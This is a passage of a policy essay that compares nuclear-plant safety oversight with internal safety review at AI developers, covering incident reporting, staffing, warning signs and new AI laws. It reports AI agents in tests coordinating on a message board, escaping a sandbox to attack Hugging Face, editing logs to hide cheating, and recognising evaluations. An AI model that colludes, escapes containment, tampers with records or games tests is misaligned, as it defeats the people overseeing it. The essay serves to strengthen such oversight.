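Each signal had an innocent explanation. The THORP gauge was known to be faulty, the June alert came from a hacking test, and the July outage looked like a security problem in one service. OpenAI says it first understood the whole incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as one of misaligned models. In July, the responders therefore closed the agents' known ways in and rebuilt the service. This had the side effect of wiping the message board, the best evidence that the agents were working together. The agents had a new message board the day after testing resumed.

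The warning signs were also spread among different people. At THORP, laboratory staff saw the samples, operators saw the gauge, and accountants saw that uranium was missing. At OpenAI, the employees who wrote to executives, the team that saw the message board and the on-call responders each knew something the others could have used. Neither company had anyone with the job of combining such reports and the authority to act on them, which is largely what an internal oversight function is for.

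The 1999 case seems different because workers deliberately falsified records, but it may become the most relevant one for AI. During its investigation, OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating. A reviewer who relies on records that a model can edit is in the same position as Kansai Electric, which received a neat spreadsheet of invented measurements. Developers should keep the raw records where the model can't access them and compare them with what the model reports.

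The cases also differ in speed. The THORP leak went on for about eight months, long enough for several meetings of a nuclear safety committee (NSC). At OpenAI, 60 days passed between the first note and the attack on Hugging Face, so a committee that met every three months might not have met at all in between. Only 14 days passed between the June alert and the attack, and the agents were back on the internet one day after the tests resumed. Committees are therefore the wrong defence against this kind of failure, except that they can insist beforehand that staff have clear rules for stopping a run and that someone independent must agree before it restarts.

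Other developers had problems similar to OpenAI's. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had got into real systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers those incidents less serious and attributes them to an outside supplier's mistakes in setting up the tests. But the timing suggests that the companies had not been looking hard enough before. Reviewers at any developer should be suspicious of an empty incident register.

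### How operating data and bad news reach reviewers

NSC members may question a safety case's author closely and still not learn that operators have skipped half their samples. They depend on the oversight function and the licensee's incident system to learn of such problems. LC 7 requires every licensee to have arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting incidents on its site. A committee that regularly receives the resulting records can see when the same fault recurs.

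Assessors normally finish before the work starts, so they may never learn whether the safeguards they accepted worked. A licensee can correct this by sending the original assessor a short report after six months, with data on each safeguard the argument relied on.

The review bodies at AI developers receive less information. OpenAI's SAG reviews a model when the company wants to release it, so nobody had a reason to send the SAG a report on the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, can observe meetings of the company's board, but he will learn of a problem there only if somebody has told the board about it.

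Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff send anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and these reports are a useful source of bad news. There is no public evidence that the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive alarm logs or data from monitors. The directors they choose need this information, though the trustees themselves may not.

A written incident procedure does not solve the problem by itself. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, two days after agents had reached the internet from a sandbox. The framework has a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. It made no difference, partly because it applies mostly to released models. But OpenAI also had an internal plan for AI safety incidents, and it says it is now strengthening both the plan and the way staff use it.

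Instead of reading thousands of logs, committees could ask for one current number for each safeguard in a safety case, showing whether it is operating. Even a part-time director would find such a figure hard to misunderstand. At THORP it would have been the share of required samples that operators had taken. At OpenAI it would have been the share of tool-using tests that ran under a monitor, and that share was zero for ExploitGym.

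Numbers can also be misleading. ONR warns inspectors about managers who rely on favourable indicators and stop looking for contrary evidence. BNFL's falsified spreadsheets would have produced an excellent score for completed checks. So an independent person has to check a few of the figures against the raw data, and staff need a way to send bad news directly to the reviewers. At OpenAI, any serious incident report could go automatically to the SSC's chair at the same time as to management. Managers might object that he would receive many false alarms, but he could have them sorted if he were given staff.

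### Losing the people who review

BNFL's lack of independent inspectors in 1999 was a warning sign that an outsider could have noticed without knowing anything about fuel pellets. Companies usually weaken their safety reviews without announcing it, by reorganising, leaving posts empty or moving experienced people to other work. Each of these decisions can be sensible.

LC 36, the condition on organisational change, is meant to control this. It also requires the licensee to keep adequate financial and human resources for safe operation. British regulators had seen the danger at Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland, where they found in a 1998 audit that the operator had contracted out so much work that it no longer had enough technical and managerial ability of its own.

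Licensees usually begin with a "nuclear baseline", a list of the posts and skills they need to run the site safely. Before a reorganisation, they compare the proposed structure with this list. Suppose a licensee wants to divide a team of twelve assessors among three departments. It has to show who will assess a safety case that concerns all three, who will cover the work during the move, and how it will check afterwards that nothing has been lost. All twelve may keep their jobs, but assessment could still get worse if nobody looks at the whole plant any more.

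OpenAI appears to have made a similar change in July 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies this, but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*) that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

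In both accounts, separate senior people are responsible for separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether there is still a team. This matters because some dangers span more than one area of risk. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and improving AI systems might worry someone who saw both results, but not a specialist who saw only one. Jain may well be the person who sees both now, though she also runs the rest of the safety department.

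If OpenAI held a nuclear site licence, it would have needed a written justification before the change, whichever account is correct. A page showing the old and new responsibilities would settle the dispute. An inspector would also ask about the timing. According to the Financial Times, the change came at the end of July, when the company was still investigating the worst safety incident in its history. Wired had reported on 10 July that the previous head of safety systems was leaving. Several changes at once are harder to manage than one, and in its guide ONR treats many simultaneous, poorly planned changes as a warning sign.

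By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned as well. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. One resignation is weak evidence about a large company, and people who leave in anger may exaggerate. But Robinson would have seen how the company turned test results into published claims about safety, so he was better placed than most to notice if the claims stopped matching the results.

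A good reviewer would want to know what he meant. OpenAI could have someone from outside management interview every person who leaves a safety post and send the notes to the SSC. It should also record who took over the work and when. If three or four people with similar jobs leave within a few months, the board should treat it as a safety matter and not leave it to the personnel department. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed should count as departures too.

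### Warning signs and where to look for them

ONR's guide to organisational culture gives inspectors nine "warning flags", which its specialists drew from studies of accidents in several industries. They are complacency and overconfidence, compromised decision-making, ineffective relations with regulators, deviation from standards, isolation from other organisations, poorly managed change, missed chances to learn, inconsistent leadership, and staff who don't feel responsible or involved. Inspectors note small signs of each during ordinary visits, then look for patterns across many visits and their colleagues' observations.

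One sign on its own means little. A blocked walkway might be an oversight, and an engineer who argues with an inspector might be right. ONR asks inspectors to record good signs too, for a fair picture. On that basis, OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting publicly that it should have responded earlier. ONR also tells inspectors to ask questions such as "How do you know?", which are harder to dismiss and often more revealing than announcing that a licensee's culture is poor.

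The following signs come from the three cases and the guide. All of them would show in records that a developer either has already or could easily keep:

- A safeguard has stopped working but the safety case still depends on it. Compare the samples operators took with the samples they owed, or the list of training runs and tests with the monitoring records.
- Results look too tidy, or a check never finds anything. The raw measurements will show this, if someone compares several batches or runs and the people or models under review can't edit the files.
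- Staff keep explaining the same alarm away. Look in the alarm log for the reason they gave each time, and who accepted it.
- A problem returns soon after the repair. The incident register should link related events, so that an outage in July leads the reader back to an alert in June and a sighting in May.
- Work restarts before anyone has explained the cause. The record of the hold point should name the person who approved the restart and the evidence they had.
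- Managers answer a safety concern by pointing to the schedule. This would show in letters of concern and the replies to them, or in ordinary emails if the company has no such letters.
- People grade a risky change as minor to avoid a review. Sample the lowest-graded changes and ask someone from another team to grade them again.
- The company hears of its own failures from outsiders. For each incident, compare the date when the company understood it with the date when a customer, a victim or a journalist did.
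- Reviewers leave and nobody replaces them, or a reorganisation divides their work. Check the list of safety posts for vacancies, and look for a justification dated before the change.
- The committee hears only good news. Its agendas and papers for the past year will show how many incidents it discussed, and how long after they happened.

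## Where the comparison with nuclear power breaks down

The most obvious thing the AI industry lacks is a regulator like ONR, which can order the licensee of a British nuclear site to act when its inspectors find warning signs like these. An outsider who finds them at an AI developer can usually do little more than publish them. But internal review at a nuclear site also relies on well-understood physics and on timetables measured in years, and it seldom faces pressure from a competitor who is about to launch a better product.

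### Laws instead of a licence

A nuclear safety committee (NSC) has influence partly because ONR reads its minutes and learns when the licensee rejects its advice. No law requires an AI developer to send a government the minutes of an internal safety committee or to report when it rejects the committee's advice. Several laws and codes do require developers to report on safety, and some cover limited parts of internal review.

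#### California

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It applies its strictest requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff follow it.

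The developer chooses what to put in these descriptions. A committee of three executives would be enough, as long as the developer described it accurately. If the developer ignored its own framework, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This summary is the Act's closest equivalent to the minutes that ONR receives, but managers can write it without mentioning that a reviewer disagreed. The Act does not let the office halt a training run or block a release.

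The Act does more for individual reviewers. It protects employees responsible for assessing the risk of critical incidents, which probably includes members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the writers of its dissent reports. If such an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with its directors every quarter, except any director a report accuses. But the Act protects only warnings about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act, so it may not protect a reviewer who merely finds the evidence weak.

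Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition is narrow, and most of it requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it. British nuclear licensees have to record and investigate much smaller events, because a small failure often reveals a weakness that could cause a larger one.

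#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of SB 53, including the quarterly summaries, but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, 2026). The office may write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York is the state most likely to end up with something like ONR.

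Illinois goes further into internal review. Its SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, but the main duties start on 1 January 2028, when each large developer must begin hiring an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the conditions: the auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must examine the developer's internal controls and governance as well as its compliance. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

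An auditor with that brief could reasonably ask for a safety committee's minutes. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. If a framework gives the committee only the right to comment, the auditor will check whether it had the chance to comment.

From 2027, Illinois also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles licensing, but the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the state does not assess the company's safety before accepting it.

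#### The European Union

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the most specific provisions on who should review what. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and providing assurance about systemic risks. The code's examples of who could provide assurance include a head of internal audit. A developer that followed these provisions closely would have much of the audit function that Jonas Schuett proposed in 2024.

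Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined. The duties in the EU's AI Act also apply to companies that don't sign, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. Officials therefore receive the safety argument, but the company can keep its reviewers' objections in its own files.

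#### Federal access before release

Of these arrangements, only the US government's is known to have taken a model off the market. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

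A nuclear licensee can read ONR's guides before it submits an application. AI developers had less guidance in early November, when, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Officials who test a finished model also learn little about whether anyone inside the company objected to it.

| Rule | In force | What officials receive | Does it reach internal review? |
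|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Partly: the developer describes its own process |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Partly, and the new office can add reporting duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; redacted audits | Yes, through audits of controls and governance |
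| EU Code of Practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | A report on each model | Yes, for signatories: it covers oversight and assurance |
| US pre-release access | June 2026 | Access to the model | No |

All three state laws define a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold, so they may miss some of the models that most need review. Jared Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used less computing power than that, including some that advanced the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

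No American or European official has a clear right to know when a developer overrules its reviewers. A developer could volunteer this information by adding a page on unresolved disagreements to the quarterly summary it already sends to California. The company would risk little embarrassment because the Act exempts these summaries from public-records requests. An Illinois auditor could later check that the page was complete.

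日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose making an incident public, and that the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides if people disagree. But the SAG's members depend on the company's leaders for reappointment, so it would be better for someone outside management to decide disputed cases.

### Assessing safety without settled science

Nuclear assessors start from undisputed physics. They know how quickly fuel heats up when cooling stops and at what temperature its metal cladding fails. They also know from decades of operation how often pumps fail to start.

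Nuclear safety reviewers have numerical risk targets. Under the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), accidents at a site should not expose anyone outside it to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death a year. Below one in a million, inspectors need not press for further improvement, though the licensee must still take any reasonable precaution. For the chance of an accident that would kill 100 people or more, the corresponding annual figures are one in 100,000 and one in ten million. Engineers can dispute the calculation behind a safety case while agreeing on what result would be too high.

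AI rules specify how large a catastrophe must be, but not how likely. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Neither state sets a numerical threshold for "material". One developer could estimate the annual chance of such an event at one in a hundred and another at one in a million, and both could call their risk acceptable.

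In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to keep risks within "acceptable levels" and to estimate their severity and probability, but it sets no numerical limit. It grades models in tiers based on what they can do. The tiers for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, "remain exploratory" except where they concern AI self-improvement. OpenAI also describes its whole approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. That is honest, and better than inventing a number, but it leaves an assessor who thinks the company is accepting too much risk without a firm standard to judge it against.

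Nobody else has solved the problem either. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that the world's risk management frameworks "are still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". Feakins and colleagues call even the debate about safety cases for frontier AI nascent.

#### Models that recognise a test

A pump behaves the same way on a test rig as in a reactor if the temperature and pressure match, but a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In the same international report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The trend has continued, with OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reporting more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra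 could distinguish the evaluation from real use.

The car industry has had a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers in West Virginia exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model can behave differently during tests without anyone having programmed it to, so the developer may be as unaware of the difference as the assessor.

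Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without misbehaving. If it misbehaved at a rate p, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about one in a thousand. An assessor could be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. Now suppose the model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those because it recognised them. Only the other 300 tests would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the limit would rise to about one in a hundred. The assessor does not know the real share, and if it is 100%, the clean record is no evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

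Of the features borrowed from nuclear power, this weakens independent nuclear safety assessment (INSA) the most, because a careful assessor can trace every claim to its evidence and still be misled by that evidence. Developers can reduce the problem by using tests that are harder to recognise. For example, before deploying a new model internally, OpenAI replays records of its staff's real coding work and observes what the model does, according to 日本時事新聞. 卜 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines also ask training teams to track "meta-gaming", in which a model works out that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour.

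A safety case is sounder if it depends less on the model's good behaviour. OpenAI holds that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm during research, and it relies mainly on containment and monitoring at that stage. Engineers can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet without trusting the model. An assessor should give the most weight to claims that can be checked this way. The assessor should also treat a capability found in a one-off test as a minimum for what the model can do, as OpenAI already does in its governance framework.

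### Danger before release

A reactor under construction contains no fuel, so construction errors cannot cause a nuclear accident until fuel arrives, and the licensee can put a hold point before that day. A model can become dangerous gradually during training, so it is much harder to say where the corresponding hold point belongs.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls during research: the models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than customers do, and in training they take huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. In August OpenAI added that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

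The law still deals mostly with release. Under SB 53, giving a model to a company's own staff does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report first. The developer's framework must cover "extensive" internal use, but the Act does not define "extensive". The Act also does not require a review before a training run begins, so a developer can comply without holding a serious safety meeting until the model is finished.

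Speed is another difficulty. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got a limited connection to the internet, and OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes. A person began to look at the alert three minutes later, but the run did not stop for another two and a half hours. British reactor designers usually assume that operators will do nothing useful in the first half hour of a fault, because they need that time to understand it, so automatic systems have to keep the plant safe during that period. By that standard, OpenAI's staff did not do badly, and the fault was in an arrangement that relied on them to decide whether to stop the run.

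OpenAI has since built something closer to a reactor's protection system. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet during training, the job stops automatically. A central system called Control Room can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, whether or not the researchers wrote a stop function into their programs. If Control Room fails, the frontier models it governs stop too. Nuclear engineers call this fail-safe design. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop in if the power fails.

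A review committee cannot act within 35 seconds, but it can decide in advance what should trigger a stop. It can also ask for the results of unannounced drills and an estimate of how much damage a model could do before its output ends. A hold point before internal deployment is still worth having, because that is when a model leaves the sandbox.

### Years for a reactor, weeks for a model

ONR and the Environment Agency spent more than five years, from 2007 to December 2012, assessing the design of the EPR, the reactor that EDF is building at Hinkley Point C. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. By mid-November it had decided not to release one successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and had published the system card for the next.

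An EPR should run for 60 years, so its assessment took about a twelfth of its expected working life. The same share of the eleven weeks between Astra's rating and the GPT-6.2 system card is about six days, which is enough time to read a safety case carefully but not to repeat its main experiments or wait for a supplier to find missing data.

Outside assessors have trouble keeping up even when a developer cooperates. METR's November review of Anthropic's work on automated research covered models that were nearly four months old, so it came too late to affect any decision about them.

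Assessing the things that change slowly separately would solve part of the problem. ONR did this when it assessed the EPR design before anyone had a licence to build one, and Sizewell C can now reuse much of the work done for Hinkley Point C. A developer could commission a thorough assessment of its sandboxes, monitors and halt system once or twice a year. The assessor would then need to examine only what had changed with each new model, such as new abilities, new tools, or reasoning that is harder to monitor.

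The general assessment would have to specify the abilities it covers, because a sandbox that contains one model may not contain a later, more capable one. OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment, and an assessor could use the results to decide when the assessment is no longer valid.

#### The complaint that British regulation is already too slow

Some people who know British nuclear regulation well would not recommend it as a model. In February 2025 the UK government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which makes 47 recommendations, describes Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations. It attributes this to several regulators with overlapping duties, a culture that puts process ahead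 of results, and excessive caution about risks that are already very small. The review's most quoted example is Hinkley Point C, where measures to protect fish will cost about £700 million.

The best argument for its position is about safety as well as money. A regulator gets blamed for an accident it allowed, but hardly anyone blames it for a power station that opened ten years late. During the delay, the country burns more gas, which also harms people. Each extra reviewer has the same reason to ask for one more study, and nobody in the process is responsible for counting the expense and harm those studies add.

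Delaying an AI model for review can also leave people at risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when advanced AI can help people repair security flaws before attackers get similar tools. If a model spends six months of that period in review, hospitals and water companies stay vulnerable for longer. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument could still be right.

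The Taskforce's criticisms apply much more to a nuclear site's regulators than to its internal reviews. For example, no NSC imposed the environmental duty to protect fish. A committee and a few assessors cost very little compared with a power station or a frontier training run. They could still develop the habits the Taskforce criticised, which is a good reason to use graded reviews and deadlines. A developer could also record how long each review took and whether it changed anything.

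Governments may already be repeating the mistake with AI. A large developer will soon send similar summaries to three American states while also reporting to the European Union. One of the states sets a deadline of 15 days for reporting incidents, and the other two set 72 hours. Illinois will let a developer meet its requirements by following an equivalent federal regime, provided that regime also includes independent audits, but Congress has not yet created one.

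### Competition and the stock market

EDF runs all of Britain's working reactors, and a government contract fixes the price of Hinkley Point C's electricity. A delay at a nuclear plant costs a great deal, but no rival uses the time to launch a better product. If OpenAI had to hold back a model for three weeks in an eleven-week release cycle, the model would lose more than a quarter of its time as the company's newest product.

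When OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the company as having lost a contest. Days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had cited its 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. Once a company uses a risk report to argue against slowing down, the people who review the report are also reviewing the company's competitive position, and their colleagues will know that.

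Both companies were also heading for stock market listings. A listing brings some discipline, since investors can sue over false statements about safety. But a listed company's share price also falls when a release is delayed, and many of the employees who write and review safety cases will own shares. ONR's test of independence would bar those employees from serving as independent members of a committee, but a developer needs staff to run its internal assessments.

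After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect each member's plants. The companies had a strong reason to be frank, because another accident anywhere could have closed them all. AI developers share that interest to some degree, but similar inspections would expose their trade secrets to direct competitors. Sharing only information about containment failures and monitoring would be easier to arrange than full inspections.

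#### Critics who say self-review cannot work

Some critics conclude that a company in this race cannot review itself at all. The Center for AI Safety released a statement against Anthropic on 18 November 2026. Its signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international safety report, had gone further on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit.

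This view doesn't assume that anyone acts in bad faith. Suppose reviewers stop a dangerous model at one company and a rival releases a similar one two months later. The public is hardly any safer, but the careful company has lost customers, so its managers will be less willing to listen next time. They will gradually promote reviewers whose objections are easy to satisfy. Meanwhile, employing respected safety researchers helps the company recruit and raise money, which it spends on faster development. If this is right, good internal review could make matters worse.

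Recent events fit much of this account. Anthropic said it dropped its commitment to pause because of competition, and OpenAI's executives responded to a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule.

The history of nuclear power also supports the critics. British regulators never relied on internal challenge alone, and it took outside inspectors to expose how weak BNFL's internal challenge was.

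But if every careful employee followed Bengio's advice, somebody less careful would write the next dissent report. Safety staff produced the test results that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Leaving makes most sense if they go somewhere that can use what they know. New York's new office and the Illinois auditors will need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people now work for developers. A researcher who sold their shares and waited out a cooling-off period could do more good there than at a company that ignores its safety staff.

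#### Developers who ask for shared rules

OpenAI accepts that competition is a problem but wants to solve it with common rules while it builds up its own reviews. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) argued for shared safety principles among frontier developers. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) called for common measurements and incident reporting under compatible national and international standards. OpenAI has also asked governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release and to support independent assessments.

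A developer can make a good case for setting up internal review and supporting regulation at the same time. It can appoint a dissenter this week, while legislation takes years, and regulators can then base a rule on what the company has tested. Once the rule binds every developer, a chief executive who delays a model no longer loses the market to a less careful rival, and internal reviewers can cite a requirement that their managers cannot change.

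OpenAI's latest proposal, of 30 November, would limit how far future systems can exceed human abilities and move those limits as confidence in safety grew. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before continuing, beginning with how well people can monitor the model. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company suggests using a measure called perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold.

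Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next, so a model with a perplexity of eight is about as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is an attractive trigger because it is easy to compute and hard to dispute. But Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. That work could make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its perplexity, so developers would have to rely mostly on the other tests.

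OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the monitoring check. Developers would also have to agree on who examines that evidence and who can order a pause. Until they do, a reviewer at OpenAI cannot use the proposal to stop a training run.
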